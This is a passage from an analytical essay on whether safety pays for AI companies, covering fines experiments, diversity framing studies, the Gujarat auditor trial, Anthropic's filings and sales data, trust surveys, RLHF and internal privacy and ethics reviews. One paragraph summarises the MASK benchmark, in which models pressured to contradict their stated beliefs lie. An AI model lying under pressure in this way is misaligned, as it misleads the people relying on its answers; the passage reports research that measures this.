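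In *Fines versus Damages*, Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020) kept the payment after an accident the same and varied whether it was a fine or damages. When the fines went to a good cause, people invested less in preventing accidents under fines than under damages. This fits poorly with the idea that compensating the victim is what makes harm feel acceptable. Perhaps any payment that appears to do some good can ease a person's conscience, but the two experiments don't support a simple rule about where the money should go.

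### Business and moral arguments for the same policy

Experiments that vary the reasons people hear are more relevant to the business case for safety than experiments on fines, because making that case, unlike imposing a fine, doesn't change what people pay. Many of the experiments on reasons concern workplace diversity.

Georgeac and Rattan (2023), in *The business case for diversity backfires*, began by using an algorithm to classify what Fortune 500 companies wrote about diversity. Georgeac told Time that a little under 80% made the business case and 1–2% made the fairness case, that diversity is the right thing to do. Almost all the others gave no justification.

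Georgeac and Rattan then ran five experiments in which members of underrepresented groups read an employer's business case or another statement about diversity. The samples were 151 LGBTQ+ professionals, 371 and 509 participants in two studies of job seekers in science and engineering, 480 African American students, and a final group of 1,019. LGBTQ+ professionals, women in science and engineering, and African Americans all expected to feel less at home in a company that made the business case than in one that made the fairness case, which made them less interested in joining. Men in science and engineering did not react this way.

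Some of the experiments included a statement that supported diversity without giving a reason. In the interview with Time, Georgeac said that the fairness case did about half as much harm as the business case, and that the statement without a reason did best. She also described a separate experiment with practice interviews for consulting jobs. Interviewers who didn't know what the candidates had read gave lower marks to women who had just read a business case than to women who had just read a fairness case. Men's marks did not differ.

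These results show that a business justification can put off the people a policy is meant to help. They are less informative about whether it weakens the policy, because no employer in the experiments changed anything. The mechanism may also be specific to diversity. Georgeac and Rattan found that the business case made people worry that colleagues would judge them by stereotypes. A filter against chemical weapons may not raise a similar worry, because it protects strangers who will never read the company's reasons for having it.

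Georgeac and Rattan found the effect repeatedly in their own studies. However, FORRT's *Social identity contingencies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a failed attempt to repeat a related experiment from a 2008 study of diversity messages. The original experiment found that when a workplace had few minority staff, signs of fairness raised trust among Black but not White participants. Because that experiment was different, the failed replication doesn't refute Georgeac and Rattan's later work, but it is a reason to want an independent replication of their findings.

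Managers decide whether a policy survives, so their reactions matter more here than those of job applicants. In a talk, the management professor David Mayer summarised three studies of how a company's reasons for valuing diversity affected managers' hiring plans (Mayer (2016), in *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?*). The business case had no direct effect overall, but, as in the laboratory experiment on fines, the effects differed by audience. The business case worked better with white men, while the moral case worked better with women and minorities.

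Many people avoid moral arguments at work even when they have moral aims. When Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, cancelled events in Indiana in 2015 to protest a religious-freedom law, he said he had "deliberately sought to make a business case". In *The money or the morals?*, Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) examined whether avoiding moral arguments helps employees persuade their managers to act on a social issue.

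*Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money*, a summary from Mayer's business school, Michigan Ross, describes two surveys by Mayer and colleagues. One asked 141 working adults about times they had raised a social issue with management. In the other, which covered 88 pairs of employees and managers, the employees reported what arguments they had used and the managers rated how persuasive they had been. Moral language that fitted the company's mission was more effective than economic language or moral language without that link. The researchers found that anticipated guilt explained the effect better than inspiration did, so managers seem to have acted because they would have felt bad about refusing. But employees chose their own words in these surveys, and they may have used moral language mostly with managers who were already sympathetic.

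In an experiment, the researchers asked 170 adults to imagine being supervisors at a manufacturing company where an employee had suggested a green technology. According to Michigan Ross, participants found the employee more persuasive when the proposal promised an economic benefit than when it appealed to morality. Mayer thought they might have been following their idea of how a manager ought to decide. The result is evidence that a business argument can raise support for a safeguard, at least among people playing a role. The published abstract presents the same experiment as support for moral language that matches a company's values. Both accounts could be right if matching a company's values made moral language much more persuasive, but moral language was still less persuasive than economic language on average.

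A business argument may therefore be a sensible way to get a safeguard adopted, but these persuasion studies don't follow people long enough to show whether the safeguard lasts. Glyphy's *Why the ‘business case’ for diversity isn’t working* reports that when an organisation performs badly, people who believe in the business case are more likely to consider diversity efforts ineffective and to support cutting them. This is a secondhand report, and believers probably differ from other people in many ways. But the result is what one would expect if the argument for adopting a policy also gave people a reason to abandon it when performance is poor.

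Companies don't choose their justifications at random, but an experiment on AI could assign them randomly. Researchers could tell half of a group of product managers that a release test wins customers, and the other half that the company owes it to the public, then tell everyone that the test was losing sales and ask whether they would keep it. But a real safety framework changes over months, after arguments between executives, lawyers and safety staff. The experiments on fines and framing mostly measured individuals over a much shorter time, and none observed a firm rewriting a rule.

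### Who pays the auditor

A two-year trial in India studied real firms, but it tested how auditors were paid rather than how people argued for safeguards. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly compliance report from an outside auditor. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, much as some manufacturers choose their own certifiers.

Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000,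 so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants were buying the cheapest certificate, as the theory of hidden quality would predict.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half to a new system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
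- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate air pollution. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough for a plant to pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

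The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen or paid them. This makes it unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the drop was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The dirtiest plants improved most, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Part of the difference comes from a few very high readings at plants under the old system. Capping them reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the readings were genuine.

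Honest reports probably led to cleaner plants because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten, and it reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. An honest report would put much less pressure to change on a company that can overrule its auditor.

The trial can't show that changing who pays is enough by itself, because plants received all four parts together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would get more business, even with a fixed fee and occasional checks.

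AI companies could copy how the Gujarat experiment paid and assigned auditors. A common fund could pay outside evaluators, and a regulator or industry body could assign them at random, so that an evaluator would gain nothing by pleasing the company. Paying for accuracy would be harder, because there may be no measurement that can settle whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutants with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks, and compare the result with a numerical limit.

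## Surveys and sales data: does safety win customers?

The experiments on fines and auditors do not show whether safer AI products sell better, which is the central factual claim of the business case. Anthropic is the obvious company to test this on, because it has built its reputation on safety and earns its money mainly from businesses.

### What business customers say

Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, collected reasons that large companies gave for choosing Claude. The best evidence that safety mattered came from Salesforce. Nick Johnston, who leads its technology partnerships, said that customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. A bank suffers much of the harm itself if its chatbot leaks account details, so it has good reason to pay for a more secure model.

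The other companies mostly talked about performance. The design software company Figma was impressed by the code Claude wrote. The drug company Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time to compile clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to about 10 to 15 minutes. Microsoft found it better at spreadsheets and presentations, and IBM liked how it handled old programming languages. Only one of the five companies mentioned security, and it was relaying its customers' views. A journalist chose these examples, so they are not a random sample.

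Anthropic's executives use "safety" broadly enough to cover most of these reasons. Kate Jensen, who runs its business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers choose Claude because they trust it to work. Her test was "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" Reliability in this sense attracts customers to any software. It is not evidence that anyone pays for a filter that stops someone else from making a bioweapon.

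### What Anthropic told investors

Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses. The company emphasized the conflicts more when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus of 26 October, says that Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its purpose of developing AI responsibly. The company also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

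Companies can face lawsuits for leaving a risk out of a prospectus, so they tend to list everything. Anthropic's risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The warnings are therefore weak evidence of what will happen, and the passages describing what has already happened are more useful. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve its defences against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as EconoTimes reported. Anthropic gave up speed for this safeguard, but a company might do so out of self-interest, since the weights are its most valuable asset.

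*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that regulators have already used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny than "less transparent competitors" receive. This complicates the economists' remedy for hidden quality, which is to let buyers see how safe a product is. Regulators and critics can read the same disclosures, so a company that reveals a flaw may face consequences that a secretive rival avoids. In another quoted passage, Anthropic says that any safety incident could seriously damage its business, "whether actual or perceived, and regardless of fault or frequency". This gives the company a commercial reason both to prevent incidents and to keep people from hearing about them.

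Safety can also lose customers for political reasons. Anthropic warned that its positions on AI policy could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

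In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that Anthropic understated the conflict between safety and profit in its filing. He argues that the company wanted to look as normal as possible to investors and so played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Its lawyers had a reason to exaggerate the risks and its sales staff had a reason to minimise them, so it is hard to say which way the filing leans.

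### What businesses buy

Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment, so it can see which AI companies its customers pay. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) puts the May shares at 41% for Anthropic and 39% for OpenAI. Chang (2026) used Ramp's data on more than 70,000 US companies to report in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* that OpenAI was gaining ground again by August.

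OpenAI leads on a different measure, the platform businesses mainly use to build AI agents. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey of 162 enterprises in which 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. Among enterprises that had Anthropic's platform, only 38% made it their main one, compared with 69% of those that had OpenAI's.

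Neither dataset includes a question about safety, so neither can show how many customers Anthropic's reputation for safety won. But that reputation probably didn't change much between April and August, while the company's position relative to OpenAI changed, so something else must explain most of the movement. Begeek names performance, price and data restrictions as the reasons companies switch. Safety could still account for part of Anthropic's steady base of customers, but a comparison over time can't detect that effect.

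Sales of Anthropic's own models offer a slightly better comparison, because the same company makes them all. Claude Fable 5 was its most powerful and most expensive model on general sale when it came out in June 2026. Two months later it made up only about 11% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic products, and the cheaper Opus 5 had overtaken it, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 赵 in *AI商业模式遭冲击*. Analysts and investors blamed the price and said older models were good enough for most work. The US government had also forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for part of June, but investors thought this mattered less to buyers by August.

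### A safeguard that kept customers away

Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, gave a data storage rule as another reason for Fable 5's slow start. Anthropic required companies using its most powerful models to let it keep their prompts and the models' answers for 30 days. Many businesses want a supplier to keep none of their data. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) lists source code, financial records and privileged legal documents among the things they were reluctant to hand over. 赵 attributes the rule to the Trump administration, whereas Popular AI describes it as Anthropic's own.

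This is the conflict between safeguards A and B in a real product. Keeping logs helps a company notice when someone uses its model for a cyberattack, which mostly protects third parties, while deleting them protects the customer's secrets. Both count as safety, but a supplier can't fully provide both.

Anthropic changed where the logs are kept. In September it described automated monitoring that runs on customers' own cloud servers, with analysis of some data where there was "substantial evidence" of misuse (TechRadar, *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*). By 23 November, enterprise customers could store the prompts and responses themselves (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*).

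Whether this weakened the safeguard depends on how well the monitoring works from inside a customer's cloud. If it catches the same misuse as before, Anthropic found a way to satisfy customers and still protect outsiders, as defenders of the business case would hope. If investigators now see less misuse, or see it later, the safeguard is weaker even though the 30-day requirement survived. Only a comparison of detection rates before and after the change could settle this. Either way, the episode is evidence about demand, because customers wanted more confidentiality and pushed against a safeguard that mostly protected other people.

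### Low trust and rising use

Businesses buy through specialists who can test a model, but the general public can't test one, so advocates such as Wilson argue that people need to trust AI before they will use it. Several large surveys have measured both trust and use, including the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, and *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. The largest is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG. The survey questions below are paraphrased.

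| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
| Bentley–Gallup, May 2025 | About 3,000 US adults | How much do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | 31% "some" or "a lot" |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | About 3,000 US adults | Should there be safety and data-security rules even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
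| Gillespie and colleagues, winter 2024–25 | 48,340 people in 47 countries | Are you willing to trust AI? Do you use it regularly? | 46% willing to trust, 66% use it regularly |

American opinion of AI seems to have soured since then. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites a newer Gallup survey in which trust in businesses' use of AI fell after two years of gains, and nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they could trust AI only rarely or sometimes. Use kept climbing anyway, and Pew had already found that 34% of US adults had tried ChatGPT by early 2025, about twice the share in 2023.

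One explanation is that the surveys ask about different kinds of trust. A person can distrust what businesses do with AI, worry about its effect on society, and still use a chatbot to draft a letter they will check before sending. Most of the harms they fear would happen even if they stopped using it. Some people also have little choice, because their employer has built AI into the software they use at work.

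Use of AI might have risen faster if people had trusted it more, so rising use doesn't prove that trust is irrelevant. Gillespie and colleagues found more trust and more use in emerging economies than in rich ones, which fits Wilson's argument. But these countries differ in many other ways, including their people's age and optimism about technology. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, trust fell as adoption grew. The surveys therefore do not support the strong claim that low trust will hold adoption back. They are compatible with the weaker claim that trust makes some difference but convenience and price can easily outweigh it.

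### Does talking about safety frighten people?

Gioino argues that Anthropic's emphasis on safety makes the public trust AI less. She compares Anthropic with airlines, which learned to keep safety out of their advertising. The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, since any of these might make a customer think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, said the disaster persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

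Anthropic has gone much further than Pan Am did. One of its television advertisements showed a burning house, a crowd being scanned by facial recognition and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether AI can be trusted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had thought it was satire.

The argument is plausible, but Gioino doesn't test it. The polls she cites measure attitudes to AI in general, which would probably have worsened somewhat without Anthropic's advertising. She also reports Amodei's own explanation, that the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing some people an advertisement about safety and others one about usefulness, then recording which product they signed up for. Gioino also accepts that the talk of danger reassured engineers, investors and corporate buyers. If both effects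 are real, a company should talk about safety when selling to banks, but perhaps not when selling to teenagers.

Airlines also complicate the business case for safety, because they kept maintaining their aircraft after they stopped advertising safety. The law required maintenance, and a crash would still have been ruinous. An industry can therefore keep its safeguards without using them to attract customers, as long as it has other reasons to keep them.

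### Labels and what people pay for

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302. Participants said how much they trusted AI systems and how willing they were to use them, with and without a certification label, in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. The label raised both trust and willingness, more strongly when the stakes were high. In the interviews, it eased worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well the model performed.

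The participants weren't buying anything, so they gave up nothing by saying they would prefer a certified product. A label might also raise trust just as much if the certificate behind it were worthless, a danger the Gujarat audits illustrate.

Experiments with real money or real favours come from privacy research, and their results are mixed. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2011) had people shop online using search results that showed how well each seller protected personal data. When the ratings were easy to see, some buyers paid slightly more to use a seller with better privacy. This is good evidence that a clear label can persuade buyers to pay for a safeguard, at least one that protects them.

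Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, asked students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for their friends' email addresses and offered some of them a free pizza in return. The offer made students less likely to give false addresses to protect their friends' privacy, even when they had said they cared about privacy. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but together they fit the theory that people are more willing to pay for their own protection than for other people's.

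### Safety research that improved the product

Sometimes a safety technique sells because it makes the product better overall. The most important example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers concerned with alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, developed much of it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT.

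The researchers began with GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it received and often failed to do what the user wanted. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, they adjusted the fine-tuned GPT-3 so that its answers earned higher scores from the reward model.

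Raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made up facts less often. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but it did not do significantly better on tests of bias. When told to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better.

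During training, the researchers asked the contractors to put helping the user first, even when a request might be harmful. As one might expect from that choice, the qualities that users wanted improved most, while protection for other people improved less or depended on the user asking for it.

OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, which made the method a natural target for people who thought AI was moving too fast. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the technique at OpenAI, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought that aligning models by the simplest workable method was a necessary step towards harder problems, such as supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. He also thought the research had sped up AI only slightly, because imitating good examples would have worked nearly as well for the products of the time, and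 companies would have found human feedback for themselves as it became more valuable. He argued that holding it back might even have been dangerous, because people would have underestimated what models could do and then faced a more sudden jump in capabilities.

Critics replied that the timing mattered. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments below the essay that the technique had helped make language models something people wanted to buy, and that ChatGPT's success then drew investment and competitors into the field. The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened without the technique. If plain imitation would have produced a similar hit within a few months, Christiano is right that the acceleration was small. But if human feedback made the difference to users, a safety technique sped up the spread of a technology whose other risks it had not solved.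 As in the example with growing use, each conversation could become safer while the total risk rose.

### Which kinds of safety come with capability

If some safety work mainly makes models more capable, companies will do it anyway, and calling it safety makes their record look better than it is. In *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called this "safetywashing" and proposed a way to detect it. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks.

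The researchers collected the scores of dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Models that did well on one test usually did well on the rest, so the researchers could use principal component analysis, a statistical method, to reduce each model's results to a single capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean that a model's capability rank did not help predict its safety rank.

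Scores on some well-known benchmarks had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. These included ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which uses questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Scores on tests of bias, sycophancy and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) did not rise with capability in the same way. More capable models did much worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where less knowledge counts as safer.

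The design of a test could change the result. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, tracked capability closely because it also rewards correct answers, while a measure of calibration error alone did not track capability closely.

A safety property can matter even if it correlates highly with capability. People benefit when a model stops repeating medical myths, whatever the reason. But a high correlation suggests that the improvement would have come without a separate safety effort. The method compares existing models, so it can't show that capability causes the higher safety score. A developer could break the pattern by training for a property that others neglect.

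Safeguards that come with capability need little business justification, because customers already pay for capability. But resistance to misuse and a model's lack of knowledge about weapons need someone willing to fund them for another reason, unless customers can see these safeguards and care about them.

Several of the same researchers later used this distinction to design a new test. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues asked a model what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. They counted a lie only when the model contradicted its stated belief, so honest mistakes did not count. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A customer who chooses the most accurate model may therefore not get the one least likely to lie.

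## Interviews inside companies: privacy officers and AI governance staff

A safeguard that customers won't pay for needs somebody inside the company to argue for it. That job often falls to a privacy officer or a member of an AI governance team, who can review a product but may have no authority to change it. Without that authority, the reviewer needs the product team's consent, and the easiest way to get it is to talk about what the team already wants. The International Association of Privacy Professionals gave its members this advice in 2007, when *For CPOs and Their Firms* suggested that chief privacy officers read the same books as their chief executive and present privacy as part of the trust those books discussed.

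Researchers have since interviewed people inside companies to find out how they handle privacy, and two groups of interviews give very different pictures.

### Privacy officers who spoke of trust

The favourable picture comes from *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013). Their project conducted more than sixty interviews in North America and Europe between 2008 and 2012, mainly with the people in charge of privacy at large companies. They asked experts to name the leaders in the field, so the results describe admired companies rather than typical ones.

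The American officers all mentioned customers' expectations when explaining what privacy meant, and said that it "equates to trust". They belonged to senior management and could take their concerns to the board. Because American privacy law was vague, executives relied on the officers' judgement. One officer's bosses had asked for "a wonderful privacy program" and left the officer to decide what that was. Another officer had twenty people working only on privacy and 300 more who handled it within their business units.

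French officers mostly described privacy as compliance with the national regulator's detailed rules. They also had far fewer resources. Few had more than one or two full-time staff, and more than half of the officers worked on privacy only part-time. One said starting the job had been like being "alone in the desert".

The officers who talked about trust therefore had more staff, but that talk may not be the reason. Bamberger and Mulligan also credit the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had begun to punish unfair uses of personal data, and laws in 45 states that made companies disclose data breaches. The best example of a business argument producing a safeguard comes from France, where in 2010 the regulator published a ruling against Acadomia, a tutoring company, and newspapers covered it widely. A privacy officer at another company warned the chief executive about the risk to the company's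 reputation, and the chief executive agreed to pay for automatic audits and for pop-ups in comment fields. This commercial argument worked because the regulator had just embarrassed Acadomia.

Even some of the poorly resourced French officers described telling meetings that a project could not go ahead, so more staff did not always mean more power to refuse. One French interviewee explained that German works councils, which represent employees, can block a new system outright, whereas French companies only have to inform theirs. The German councils' power comes from the law and doesn't depend on customers.

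The interviews are also somewhat hard to reconcile with the idea that safety is a competitive advantage. Privacy officers shared their methods freely with other companies, and one explained that protecting personal information was worth more to the industry than to any single firm. This is closer to a race to the top, although the firms were cooperating rather than competing.

Bamberger and Mulligan use Edelman's term "managerialization" approvingly. They argue that a lawyer who reviews a finished product arrives too late, because the company has already spent the money and nobody wants to start again. A trained employee in the business unit can change the design while changes are still cheap, and can raise problems that a legal requirement to notify users would miss.

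### Engineers who remembered a five-minute talk

In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the law professor Ari Waldman studied whether the officers' ideas reached the people who build products. He interviewed forty American technologists and lawyers in 2016 and 2017, finding some through other interviewees and others by approaching strangers at conferences.

Many of the technologists thought privacy meant encryption, or telling users what would happen to their data. Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case during a five-minute talk. A programmer who had worked at start-ups said that privacy "wasn't essential to our success, so it didn't get done".

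Former Google employees said that privacy review had become a formality. Google's team of privacy specialists was supposed to work alongside designers, but the former employees said the team often acted as a separate department that cleared products at the end of the design process and mainly wanted to know whether anyone could hack them. One employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

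For his 2021 book, *Industry Unbound*, Waldman interviewed or observed ninety technologists, sat in on company meetings and read internal documents. In their review of the book, *Plus ça change*, Cofone and Lalande quote a product manager who called privacy important but had "no idea what it means" beyond keeping everything secure. Engineers asked for objectives they could write code for. The companies' privacy training then left out whatever didn't fit those objectives, including what users expect and what third parties do with the data. Employees who cared about privacy learned to be "team players" and not bring it up.

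Waldman (2021) argues in *Privacy Compliance* that the industry's way of talking helped turn privacy into a matter of paperwork, and that many privacy professionals have come to regard "corporate-friendly privacy discourses" as common sense. But his interviews point to other causes too. A senior partner at a law firm told him that "privacy is whatever the law says it is", and that the law required companies to give users notice and choice. For this lawyer at least, the narrow definition came from the statutes. The pressure to be a team player also rested on the belief that privacy slows innovation, which is the opposite of the business case for privacy. The book provides good evidence that privacy was often a matter of paperwork, but weaker evidence that talk of customer trust caused this.

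### Why the two accounts differ

National differences can't explain the disagreement, because Waldman interviewed only Americans and Bamberger and Mulligan's most enthusiastic interviewees included Americans. Timing might explain some of it, since practice could have got worse between 2012, when Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews ended, and 2016, when Waldman's began. But most of Waldman's interviewees didn't describe a decline, and many had never come across a serious privacy process at all.

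The choice of interviewees is a better explanation. A privacy officer with a team of 320 can truthfully describe an impressive programme that has never contacted an engineer in the same building. This can't be the whole answer, because Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove, a privacy scholar who interviewed them about their later book, that they had also spoken to engineers in the same firms. However, experts had picked those firms as leaders, whereas Waldman's interviewees included people from start-ups. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to interview the privacy officer and a random sample of engineers at the same company at the same time.

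Sponsorship doesn't seem to explain much either. Bamberger and Mulligan received some of their funding from Intel and Nokia, but Waldman's critical article won a prize from the privacy officers' own association.

The two sides agree about enforcement. According to Waldman, some of the officers in Bamberger and Mulligan's study owed their jobs to FTC action against their employers. He also found that companies that had faced strong regulators were better at building privacy into their products. But Google set up its privacy programme under an FTC settlement, and former employees still described it as a box-ticking exercise.

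### AI ethics staff and the launch date

Early research on AI ethics staff found similar problems. In 2019 Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd described how faith in technical fixes, meritocracy and the market conflicted with ethics work in technology companies. Interviews by Rakova and colleagues, published in 2021, suggested that companies acted mostly when outsiders pressured them.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Few had met open hostility. Engineers and product managers generally liked the idea of ethical AI, but they had to meet launch dates that their leaders had set with investors in mind. One interviewee summed up the usual reply as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

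Some ethics staff responded by making the business case. Kate (all names are pseudonyms) said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." That claim was sometimes true. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, often met teams who feared his suggestions would make their models less accurate, but he had not seen that happen.

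Several interviewees mentioned a case in which the right answer was not to use AI for the feature at all. Kate's approach is limited here because it is hard to present that decision to a product team as a better product.

The interviews do not show that this language weakened any safeguard. The ethics staff used it because they already lacked the authority to require changes. It may still do harm later, if a company that values its reviewers as product advisers sees little reason to give them a veto.

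### One review, step by step

Ali and colleagues interviewed people from several companies, but combining the interviewees' accounts shows how a typical review might go. Suppose a team has built a feature that turns speech into text.

The product team has to ask for the review. Many teams ask late, after training the model and shortly before launch, and some never ask. Siva, a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that a small team could not audit every product anyway. A product can therefore go unreviewed because the person responsible for it sees no problem.

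If the team does ask, the reviewer looks for something to measure. Software toolkits can compare how well a model works for different groups of people. In this made-up case, the model gets 92% of words right for one group of speakers and 84% for another. The engineers then want to know what score they need, as one interviewee's engineers did: "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" This model would pass at 80% and fail at 85%, and often no law or agreed standard sets the threshold.

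Suppose the reviewer recommends collecting more recordings from the second group. That takes money and time, and the product manager controls both. If the work would delay the launch, the manager is likely to resist.

The reviewer's recommendation, like those of OpenAI's safety advisory group, isn't binding, so nobody has to override it. The reviewer can appeal to a vice-president, but Morgan, a former ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Appealing is also personally risky. Sam said it was dangerous to be "very loud about putting more brakes on". Dave left one company partly because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch, with nothing to protect him if he did.

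The reviewer could at least cite the speech model's error rate. James, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, worked on harms that had no comparable measure. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw strong enough evidence of this, and when the evidence was inconclusive, the company left the product unchanged. It tracked engagement closely but had poor data on harm, so the cost of a safeguard was much easier to show than its benefit.

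One remedy is to measure more harms. Dave had once heard that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics one of the company's "North Star" metrics, the figures it uses to judge its teams. That might well help with differences in error rates, but it would help less with harms that nobody knows how to measure. It could also lead staff to spend their time on metrics instead of safeguards.

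Companies can also bring the reviewer in earlier. Several interviewees said that early reviews had gone well because the team could still change direction without missing its deadline. Mulligan and Bamberger, in *The Modern Privacy Function*, reach a similar conclusion from almost a hundred interviews, and argue that everyday privacy work needs "trusted insider status, not independence". A US government privacy official told them that "you can't get in the tent if you are totally independent".

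In the Gujarat trial, auditors told the truth more often when the plants did not choose or pay them. Both findings can be right, because helping to design a product and deciding whether it may launch are different jobs. An adviser needs the team's goodwill, which someone who can stop a launch must be willing to lose, so a person given both jobs will probably advise more often than refuse.

### Formal roles and missing launch records

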